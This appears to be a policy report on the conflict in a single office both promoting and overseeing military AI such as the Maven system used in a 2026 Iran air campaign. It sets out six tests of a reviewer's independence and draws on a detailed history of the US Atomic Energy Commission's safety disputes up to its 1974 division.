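# Should the same institution both promote military AI and set its safety limits?

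## The question, and six tests of a reviewer's independence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, find targets and steer weapons. Governments want these systems in service quickly because their rivals are building them too, but they also want limits on what the systems may do. In the US Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War), a single office both speeds the adoption of AI (its purchase, fielding and use) and oversees its responsible use. The US government has combined such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and set its safety rules until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave research to one new agency and regulation to another, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

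### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel opened an air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The number of strikes reached 13,000 over 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said the opening was nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

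Planners used Claude through the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other feeds onto one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. An operator can select one, compare the forces available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Language models such as Claude let analysts ask questions about this material in ordinary English, and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. By September 2026 every US combatant command used Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*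 (2026) describes its spread into logistics and budgeting.

The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the Washington Post's reporting, gives 1,000 as the number of targets US forces struck, not the number the system suggested. It says the system suggested "hundreds of targets", with coordinates and a ranking. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helps Maven's other models work together and does not itself recommend targets. Claude was also not the only language model involved. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave sworn testimony about the use of a version of xAI's Grok. These accounts agree that Maven was central to the campaign, but how much any one language model contributed remains unclear.

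Under department policy, humans still select every target. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander before orders go out to units. Maven shortens some of these steps, but the checks within them may not keep up. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children (some earlier counts exceeded 170). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence records did not reflect the change.

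AI's role is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press accounts of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials told the New York Times human error was the more likely cause, and Kane and Chaudhry also blame outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI picks bad targets, but better evidence that a fast targeting process can carry an old mistake through to a strike.

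### One office, two jobs

The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, sets policy for the whole department. Under him, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which is also the name of the office) leads the adoption of AI and issues guidance on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trusted. The military services buy and use most of the systems. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test office, oversees trials with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Congress passes laws, approves the funding and questions officials, with help from its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

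GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI office as having principal responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department, including oversight of Responsible AI. In a strategy memo signed on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the office to measure how fast its priority projects deploy and to report on them every month. He also told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and the office must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. So an office whose superiors judge it by speed also writes the rules that could slow it down, which raises the question of why anyone should trust those rules.

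The Pentagon has a reasonable answer to this question. Since 2022, its Responsible AI policy has rested on the idea that soldiers hesitate to use tools they distrust, so making AI trustworthy also speeds its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry think the department is moving too fast for its own testers, but they agree that trust matters for adoption, arguing that commanders field only what has passed a test they trust. If they are right, the two jobs support each other much of the time.

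That seems most plausible for faults that users notice and suffer from, such as a tool that invents coordinates an analyst then has to correct. It is less plausible when the harm falls on strangers or comes to light long after the monthly report is filed, because then the people whose confidence the office needs have little reason to complain.

Another problem is that even if the office did its safety work perfectly, a listener with no other information would learn little from its assurances. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that, after the Iran strikes, Stanley told a conference his office was diligently testing its algorithms. He may well be right. But he also has to get those algorithms into use, so he would have had reason to say the same thing if the testing had been thin.

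### Three complaints that are often run together

People who distrust the arrangement may mean that the limits are too weak, that they are sound but nobody enforces them, or that they are sound but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows them. These complaints need different remedies, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A limit can be too weak even if everyone obeys it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is a problem for AI in national security generally, because AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined substitutes and so lowered the safety standard for military use. The groups it blames are mostly outside the Pentagon, so having someone other than the promoter write the limits does not guarantee stricter ones.

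Enforcing safety limits takes people and authority. The Pentagon gave its AI office ten Responsible AI posts, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were incomplete as of April, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the full audit. Better-written principles would not fill those posts or complete those tasks. The figures show that few people were in a position to notice if a system broke a rule, but they do not show that any particular system did.

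The complaint about outsiders would stand even if the rules were strict and everyone followed them. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry could find no newer public figure, and they write that nobody, inside the programme or out, can say how many of Maven's identifications over Iran were correct. GAO notes that most federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt. In late November, nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry. It does publicise the growth in its AI use, but Rogelberg (2026) points out in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the quality of the resulting work remains an open question.

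Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since no military will publish its target data in wartime. A remedy would have to show the evidence to someone who has clearance and no stake in the answer.

### Dual mandate, separation, internal independence, capture

In this report, a safety limit is a rule on what a system may do, or must show, before or during use. A waiver is permission to skip a requirement in a given case. A body with a dual mandate must both promote a technology and limit its risks.

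Separation gives the two tasks to different institutions with different heads and budgets. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety similarly obliges each member state to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (text reproduced by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, IFRC, 2020). The article also calls for a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, so a nominal split would not satisfy it.

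Internal independence keeps both tasks in one institution and protects the reviewers from the promoters. The inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended a similar arrangement for NASA, the US space agency. It called for an engineering authority with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost", as Spaceflight Now reported, and a safety office with independent funding, both of which would stay within NASA. This arrangement keeps reviewers close to the engineers and the data, but everyone still answers, a few levels up, to the same boss.

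Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving those it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests influence state intervention. The paper also lists conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all of them. A dual mandate creates a conflict from the start, whereas capture develops later and can happen even to a regulator whose only job is safety. Separating the two roles therefore removes the dual mandate but doesn't rule out capture. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks provided by vendors, so it already depends on its suppliers for much of what it knows about their products.

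### The six tests

An organisation chart does not settle whether a reviewer is independent, because a separate agency can depend on the promoter's data, and an office inside the promoter's own institution can have a budget that nobody dares cut. Six more specific questions are more useful, and they apply to every case that follows, civil and military. Who writes the limits mainly affects whether they are too weak. Who can stop a system, who funds the reviewer and who appoints its staff affect whether anyone enforces the limits. Where the reviewer gets its data and who receives its findings affect whether outsiders can tell if the limits are weak or unenforced. The questions don't measure competence, so a reviewer could pass all six tests and still be slow or wrong.

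The Columbia Accident Investigation Board provides an example for each. It was a temporary inquiry, not a standing regulator, but it had to secure its own independence from NASA before it could say how NASA's safety staff should get theirs.

1. Who writes the limit? "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a remark that Warwick reported. A margin is the room left between what a part can bear and what it will have to bear, and a manager who is behind schedule can win back time by shaving it.

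2. Who can stop a system? The board wanted NASA's new engineering authority to have complete control over technical requirements and over waivers to them, according to Spaceflight Now. If a part falls short and the authority refuses a waiver, the shuttle stays on the ground. Hegseth's January memo works the other way. It provides for a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute, which makes a limit in department policy much easier to set aside than one in an act of Congress.

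3. Who funds and staffs the reviewer? An earlier commission had described NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts left the safety organisation short of people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that NASA had fixed this, and found a safety culture "straining to hold together". Nobody has to order a reviewer to keep quiet if the reviewer has no staff.

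4. Who appoints and removes its head? NASA's own chief, Sean O'Keefe, appointed the board, and Democrats in Congress questioned its independence for that reason, as VOA's *NASA Panel Becoming More Independent* (2003) reported. The board then resolved that its chairman should have the power to appoint new members. Removal matters at least as much, since a head whom the promoter can dismiss has to weigh every unwelcome finding against the job.

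5. What data does it see? The board set up its own committee to double-check NASA's technical conclusions. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, explained to reporters that the board did not disbelieve NASA's data, Spaceflight Now reported, but that a truly independent report needed its own analysis. A reviewer who sees only the promoter's summary can check the arithmetic and little else.

6. Who hears its findings? The board committed itself to frequent public hearings and press briefings while it was still at work. Military reviewers can seldom do that, so the practical question is which people with clearance hear the findings, and in how much detail. For cyber operations that AI carries out, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that the answer depends on the legal authority behind the operation. Covert action goes to the intelligence committees of Congress, while military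 operations go to the defence committees in quarterly briefings, and neither set of committees sees a record of each deployment.

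## The Atomic Energy Commission: promoting reactors and setting their safety limits, 1946 to 1974

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to build more atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of that year made the commission the sole owner of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs, and treated civilian uses as a secondary goal. Five commissioners ran the agency by majority vote. The president chose them, subject to the Senate's approval, and each term lasted five years. A general manager directed the staff, and contractors did most of the work.

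A second Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1954, opened the technology to private companies and gave the commission three duties: to keep making and testing weapons, to promote the private use of nuclear power, and to protect the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, describes the aim in its *History* as ensuring safety without requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth. The fullest account of how the commission handled these duties is *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for the book and gave Walker its files but, according to the preface, did not interfere with the conclusions.

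A company that wanted to run a reactor first needed a construction permit, which the commission could grant while some technical questions were still open, and then an operating licence once the plant was built. Both the commission's own staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed each application. The committee was a panel of outside experts, most of them from universities and national laboratories.

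Congress supervised all this through a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the law obliged the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". By the early 1960s the committee authorised the commission's whole budget. With only one committee supervising it, the commission could not play congressional committees off against each other, as agencies often can.

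Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could have pressed the commission hard on safety, but it also wanted more reactors. In 1956 its Democrats backed a bill, narrowly defeated in the House, that would have ordered the commission to build six nuclear plants itself. Its most active member, the California Democrat Chet Holifield, accused critics of nuclear power of "scare tactics". The committee regularly complained that licensing took too long. The commission's safety staff therefore had no powerful group in Congress to turn to that cared more about safety than growth.

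### The Fermi reactor, 1956

In January 1956 a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder. A fast breeder runs on fast neutrons, whereas most reactors use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. Its spare neutrons turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, which lets it produce at least as much fuel as it uses. The coolant is liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Two months before the application, part of the core of the commission's own small breeder in Idaho had melted during an experiment.

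The advisory committee reported on June 6. It found "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that experiments could provide the missing information before the planned start-up unless the commission expanded its own breeder research. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on the design, added in a letter that a technology this new was likely to bring "serious surprises", many of them in apparently trivial details. He thought a prototype was the way to reduce them.

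The commission's licensing staff agreed that nobody yet knew enough to run the reactor safely. But they thought the company and the commission could settle the open questions during construction, and recommended a permit on that condition. On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit three to one. The dissenter, Thomas Murray, asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the other three refused.

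*Controlling the Atom*, a 1984 history by Mazuzan and Walker, shows how the advisers' doubts became public without the commission's help. On June 28 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the commission had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray read the advisers' conclusions to the same subcommittee to argue for more research money. When the Joint Committee asked for the full letter, the commission sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee returned the letter, and its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, told the governor of Michigan what was in it.

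The permit was less reckless than this suggests, because it did not allow anyone to operate the reactor, and the advisory committee's own chairman called the arrangement "temporarily a happy solution". But a conditional permit postpones the difficult decision until the company has built its plant, when a licence is harder to refuse. Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court upheld the commission in 1961.

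On October 5, 1966, two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Investigators eventually found that two pieces of zirconium sheet had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium. The builders had installed the sheets as a safety measure, to spread out molten fuel, but had left them off the construction drawings. The accident was a very good example of the kind of surprise in a trivial detail that Brooks had described. But the operator shut the reactor down, no sodium leaked, and the raised radiation stayed local, which is roughly what the licensing staff had expected of an accident there.

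The affair had two institutional results. In 1957 Congress gave the advisory committee a basis in law, told it to review every plant, and required its recommendations to be public. Anderson and Holifield, both keen promoters, also wanted to split the commission in two, but Congress did not go that far. Until 1961, Harold Price, the lawyer who led the licensing staff, reported to the general manager, who also ran the promotional programmes. That year the commissioners had Price and the regulatory staff report directly to them instead. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that this arrangement lasted until January 1975, when two new agencies took over under an act of October 1974. It was in place for every dispute described below except the first version of the accident study.

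### The accident study and its missing sequel

In the mid-1950s private insurers would insure a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, and manufacturers said they could not go ahead without more coverage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage. While considering the bill, the Joint Committee asked the commission how bad an accident could be.

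Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a study known as WASH-740. In the worst case it considered, an accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage outside the plant. The study put each reactor's yearly chance of a major accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and described this as little better than an educated guess. The study became public and had little effect on the bill.

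In 1964, with the act due for renewal, Holifield asked for an update. Some commission staff hoped that seven more years of experience would lead to lower estimates. But the model plant now had perhaps five to ten times the electrical output, and the Brookhaven team would not assume that safety equipment would work in the worst case. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team then decided to leave out casualty figures, but its estimates still included about $17 billion in damage and contamination of an area that could be as large as Pennsylvania.

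If the study assumed that containment buildings and cooling systems would work, the estimated harm outside the plant would be too small to justify federal insurance, but if it assumed that they would fail, opponents of nuclear power would have a terrifying number to quote. Officials in the commission's reactor development division wanted the team to study a milder accident instead.

Clifford Beck, the regulatory staff's senior scientist, hoped to balance the damage estimates with evidence that such accidents were very unlikely, and hired a research firm to calculate the odds. American reactors of all kinds had by then run for a combined 1,500 years without a catastrophe. From that record the firm could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. If the true chance were one in 500, the probability of running that long without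 a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 percent. The firm's experts believed that the real risk was lower, but the record was too short to show it and they had no other data.

Beck also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, which urged the commission not to publish the details. John Palfrey, a commissioner who at first wanted to publish, pointed out that the commission was considering reactors near large cities while insisting on federal insurance. In effect, it would be accepting for city residents a risk it considered too large for the companies that built the reactors.

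Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the decision. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had chaired the commission since 1961, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg wrote that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had found, but he gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded a trade magazine not to mention the new study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a plant in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed, which was true only in the sense that nobody had finished it. Congress extended the insurance for ten years.

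Walker thinks engineers lost little from the commission keeping the update quiet, since it contained no important new method, but he also concludes that the commission's commitment to nuclear development had compromised its regulation. Beck, who proposed the first version of a summary without numbers, belonged to the regulatory staff, which had by then reported separately for four years. So the separate reporting line did not stop the regulatory staff from helping to keep the study quiet.

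### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limits

In 1969 the commission's rules allowed a plant to expose an individual member of the public to 500 millirem of radiation a year, and a population group to an average of 170. Natural sources give a person roughly 100. That autumn, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the commission's Livermore laboratory in California, argued that these limits were too high. They calculated that if every American received 170 millirem a year for life, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer each year, and they called for limits at least ten times lower.

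Most radiation experts rejected Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions. The two scientists had estimated the effect of small doses from that of large ones, but there was evidence that a dose does less harm when it is spread over many years. They had also assumed that the whole population of the United States would receive the permitted dose, although that limit applied at a plant's boundary. Gofman and Tamplin accepted that actual doses were far below the limit. They argued that the industry was about to grow enormously and that the limits should err on the side of caution while the harm from small doses remained uncertain.

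They apparently did not know that the commission's regulatory staff was asking for an even bigger cut. The commissioners approved the staff's numbers, but early in 1970 the Joint Committee objected and the commission backed down. In its announcement that March, the commission told plants only to keep releases "as low as practicable". This pleased almost nobody, including the industry, whose designers could not work to such a vague standard. Of 25 public comments asking for numerical limits, 19 came from utilities and manufacturers.

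In June 1971 the commission proposed numerical targets after all, over Holifield's furious objections. Plants would aim to keep the exposure of a person living at the plant boundary to about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the existing limit. Price denied that this was a response to Gofman and Tamplin. Walker thinks it unlikely that the commission would have defied the Joint Committee without public pressure, and adds that the commission also wanted to act before the new Environmental Protection Agency did.

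The commission, though it promoted reactors, thus proposed a much stricter standard than its best-known critics had first demanded. It got little credit, partly because of how it had treated them. Seaborg had argued that the commission should answer Gofman and Tamplin in open debate, and the commissioners had agreed not to restrict what the two men published. A Livermore manager nevertheless pressed Tamplin to cut parts of a paper on reactor safety. In 1970 the laboratory moved eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff to other work. Livermore and the commission blamed budget cuts and changed priorities. Other programmes had lost money too, but Walker judges the cut to Tamplin's group disproportionate and retaliatory.

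Gofman and Tamplin made calm debate harder by calling their opponents liars and incompetents, and they lost support among scientists as a result. But outsiders who could not judge the science could see that a critic of the commission had lost nearly all of his staff.

### Emergency core cooling, 1966 to 1973

Most American power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel, which sits in long metal tubes, called cladding, made largely of zirconium. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If a large pipe broke, the hot, pressurised water would rush out as steam, and the uncovered fuel would begin to overheat. An emergency core cooling system would then spray or flood the core with water from a separate supply, using its own pumps and pipes.

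Emergency cooling has to work quickly because very hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam, which produces more heat, releases hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. If the cladding shatters, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water cannot get through, and the core may then melt even if the pumps are working.

Until the mid-1960s the commission treated the containment building as the last line of defence. As plants grew larger, its experts realised that a molten core might break through. A task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with half its twelve members from industry, acknowledged this in 1967. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tried in a real accident. The task force expressed confidence that existing systems would prevent a meltdown, though Ergen and a minority of members privately thought that many of its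 conclusions rested on judgment rather than fact. The commission published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, whose main purpose was to develop new reactors, was also responsible for testing their emergency cooling systems. Its head, Milton Shaw, controlled the money for safety research. The regulatory staff could tell Shaw what they needed to know, but they could not commission the work themselves. More than once they asked for a study of designs that might survive a meltdown even if the emergency cooling failed, and Shaw's division ignored the requests.

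The most important planned experiment was the loss-of-fluid test, in which engineers in Idaho would break a pipe on a small working reactor to see whether the emergency cooling worked. In 1967 the contractor expected to start the nuclear tests in May 1971, but by early 1970 the division was predicting late 1974. Much of the delay had ordinary causes: a poor contractor, a redesign after the commission changed the purpose of the tests, and the stricter construction standards that Shaw insisted on.

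Spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors also fell, from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The White House budget office was holding down the total, and Shaw, with the commissioners' support, gave a growing share to the breeder reactor, the technology they most wanted to promote. The budget office had also asked why the commission needed to spend more on finding out whether plants were safe when it was already licensing them as safe.

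#### The Idaho tests

In November and December 1970 another contractor, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, ran four small-scale trials to prepare for the larger test. Electric heaters replaced the nuclear fuel, and the core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The engineers let the cooling water escape through a break, then switched on the emergency supply. Steam pressure in the vessel held the new water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

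These results did not prove that the system would fail in a real plant. The test rig had only one cooling loop, while a power reactor has two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to get in. The engineers were worried because their calculations had not predicted the result, and manufacturers and regulators relied on the same kind of calculation to judge whether real systems would work. At about the same time, researchers at Oak Ridge found that cladding could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or 35 minutes at 1,950. Manufacturers had claimed that it would hold at temperatures up to 2,700.

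In March 1971 Price told the advisory committee that the regulatory staff might no longer be able to testify "with reasonable assurance" that the cooling systems were adequate in several plants awaiting approval. Price had asked Stephen Hanauer, the staff's technical adviser, to lead a review. Hanauer soon learned from Shaw's division that the contractor had dismantled the Idaho rig to build a better version, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the work would soon lose their jobs. He asked where else they were in trouble without knowing it.

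The commission tried to keep the results to itself, and did not tell the Joint Committee until two of the committee's members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post put the story on its front page on May 26. Seaborg then asked the budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. A senior official told the Joint Committee that the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

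#### The interim criteria, the hearings and the final rule

On June 19, 1971, the commission issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, effective immediately. In an accident, the cladding had to stay below 2,300 degrees and cool before it turned brittle, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was losing its coolant would be wasted, as it had been in Idaho. A few plants would have to run at lower power under the rules, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two units in Florida, and Shaw thought the rules were too cautious.

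Hanauer's review was unfinished, and some of the reviewers doubted the computer programs behind the criteria. But the Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing three days later, more than fifty applications were waiting, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. Walker concludes that the commission acted mainly for political reasons, since it could have waited for better data if technical doubts had been its chief concern.

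The criteria did not calm people down, if that was their aim. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group founded two years earlier, called for a halt to new operating licences and then attacked the criteria as vague and too lenient. Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety, William Cottrell, told the commission privately that the 2,300-degree limit might not always stop the cladding from becoming brittle. In December a licensing board, one of the three-member panels that heard individual cases, said it did not have enough information to license the Indian Point II plant in New York.

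The commission then held a public hearing on the criteria from January 1972 to July 1973. Engineers from the regulatory staff and Oak Ridge had to answer questions from opponents of nuclear power, and doubts the engineers had raised internally entered the public record.

The commission announced its final rule in December 1973. It lowered the maximum temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees and added a rule that corrosion at any point of the cladding could not exceed 17 percent of its thickness. Both changes dealt with brittleness, the weakness that the Oak Ridge experiments had exposed almost three years earlier. The temperature reduction was small after eighteen months of hearings, but it suggests that the commission's first limit had been looser than its own laboratories' evidence supported, and that the commission tightened it only after outsiders had been able to question the people who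 knew that evidence.

### Why the 1961 reform did not restore trust

After the 1961 reform, the regulatory staff reported to the five commissioners instead of to a single boss with a stake in promotion. The commissioners also had a stake in promotion, since they were responsible for the growth of nuclear power as well as its safety, and they settled conflicts between the two in private. Price acknowledged their authority over him when he told the Joint Committee, "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance." Seaborg estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

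The reform also left the research budget with the promoters. Distance from the promoters may have made things worse in some ways. Walker reports that other parts of the commission saw regulation as a backwater, and that it suited them to keep the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked. The staff moved to a building 18 miles from headquarters in 1963, though the immediate reason was a shortage of office space.

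Most importantly, people outside the commission could not see the change. A citizen in 1971 could not tell whether Price's staff had argued with Shaw's division or simply given way. But the public could see that the commission had withheld the Idaho results until a newspaper printed them, and no reorganisation could make up for that.

### The case for the commission

The commission sometimes resisted the industry. It turned down two planned reactors in California, at Bodega Head and Malibu, because of the earthquake risk. Its regulatory staff opposed building reactors in big cities, even though manufacturers insisted that existing designs were safe enough. Its reviewers usually assumed the worst, such as a complete break in the largest pipe. The industry constantly complained that the rules were too strict, which does not prove that the commission was tough but is evidence that it did not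 simply do what the industry wanted. The technical problems with emergency cooling also proved solvable, as the regulatory staff had said they would.

The commission's safety record with licensed power plants was also good. No accident at one of them is known to have injured anyone outside the plant during the commission's lifetime. Its weapons plants were exempt from licensing and have a different history. But the record for licensed plants was short, since only eleven were operating in the spring of 1971 and most of the large ones were still being designed or built. Beck's unpublished 1965 draft noted hundreds of minor incidents over seven years, including several cases of cracks and corrosion that could have led to something serious.

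The insurers' view is a useful outside opinion because their own money was at stake. In 1965, after eight years without a disaster, Holifield pressed them to raise their cover from $60 million to $100 million, and they agreed to $74 million.

### The six tests

The regulatory staff drafted the safety limits, but the promoters influenced the revisions. When the staff prepared rules for building in earthquake zones, Shaw's division objected that they would exclude too many sites. After long discussions between the two, the January 1969 draft no longer flatly banned building over an active fault, although it still made such a plant very unlikely.

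The commissioners and the licensing boards could stop a reactor. The regulatory staff could delay an application by asking for more information, or advise against it, but could not overrule the commissioners. The Indian Point case suggests that the boards were becoming a more serious obstacle by the end of 1971.

Regulation was underfunded and understaffed throughout the period. The regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, out of about 7,000 at the commission. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. In November 1966, the head of reactor licensing described the staff as already "swamped".

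Price headed the regulatory staff for seventeen years and depended throughout on the commissioners' confidence to keep his job. The commissioners also appointed the members of the advisory committee, but the committee chose its own chairman and set its own agenda, most of its members had full-time jobs elsewhere, and after 1957 the commission could not abolish it. This independence may partly explain why the committee was consistently blunter than the staff.

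The regulatory staff saw plenty of data, but most of it came from the companies applying for licences or from research that Shaw's division controlled. The staff sometimes struggled even to learn what the experiments would cost and when they would finish.

Its findings went to the commissioners, who decided how much to tell the Joint Committee and the public. The main exception was the advisory committee's report on each plant, which Congress had required the commission to make public after the Fermi affair.

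## Why Congress broke up the commission, and what the split changed

People suggested dividing the Atomic Energy Commission soon after the 1954 act made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, but Congress left it intact for almost twenty years. The conflict of interest alone was therefore not enough to cause a split. Several other things had changed by 1974, when Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

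### Warm water, Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

By 1971 the commission had lost much of the public's trust because of the disputes over radiation limits and emergency cooling. It lost more in two arguments that had little to do with reactor safety.

The first was about warm water. A power plant uses river or lake water to condense its steam, and returns that water 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. Nuclear plants gave off more waste heat than coal plants because they used their steam less efficiently. The commission refused to regulate this heat, saying Congress had given it power only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to extend its powers unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared putting nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage, according to a short history Walker and Thomas Wellock wrote for the NRC in 2010.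 That was a reasonable fear for a promoter, but the commission was also the regulator, and the fear affected what it was willing to regulate.

The second argument went to court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their work. That December the commission proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments instead of its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if a party to the case raised them, and not before March 1971. The commission feared that full environmental reviews would greatly slow licensing. Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

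The case suggests that the commission read the law as narrowly as it could when a broader reading would have slowed licensing. It is not evidence that the safety limits were weak, because the court did not find that any reactor was unsafe.

Seaborg resigned that month, and Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office. Schlesinger and another new commissioner, William Doub, decided against an appeal, and their colleagues went along with them. Utilities with nearly finished plants were furious. In October Schlesinger told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the commission "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said its role was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest". He defended the commission's earlier promotion of the industry as right when the industry was young, but thought it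 was now nearly mature.

Schlesinger's chairmanship came closest to testing whether a body with a dual mandate can win back trust by changing its attitude. The results were mixed. Environmentalists liked the speech, and National Wildlife magazine ran an article titled "There's a Bird Watcher Running the Atomic Energy Commission". But the commission was still developing the breeder reactor, and in 1972 it had to abandon a plan, announced without a thorough geological study, to bury highly radioactive waste in an old salt mine in Kansas. Schlesinger left after about eighteen months, and no law required the next chairman to keep acting as a referee.

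### The oil crisis and a new energy agency

The plan that finally divided the commission began as a plan to reorganise energy research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations describes the sequence in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the Senate's version of the bill. In March 1971 Nixon proposed a Department of Natural Resources that would have controlled policy and funding for the commission's research but otherwise left the commission intact, with both of its jobs.

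Nixon did not propose dividing the commission until June 1973. Under his plan, a new agency would take over research on all energy sources, and a five-member commission would keep the licensing. Arab oil producers began their embargo that October. In a televised address in November, Nixon asked Congress to consider these two proposals separately from his more controversial plans for a new department.

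Nixon's bill would have given the regulator little independence. It renamed the old commission, let the sitting commissioners stay without a new confirmation vote, and left the regulatory division unchanged. The regulator would have depended on outside contractors or the energy agency's staff for safety research, much as Price's staff had depended on Shaw's division. Walker and Wellock suggest that Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency partly because it could approve plants faster.

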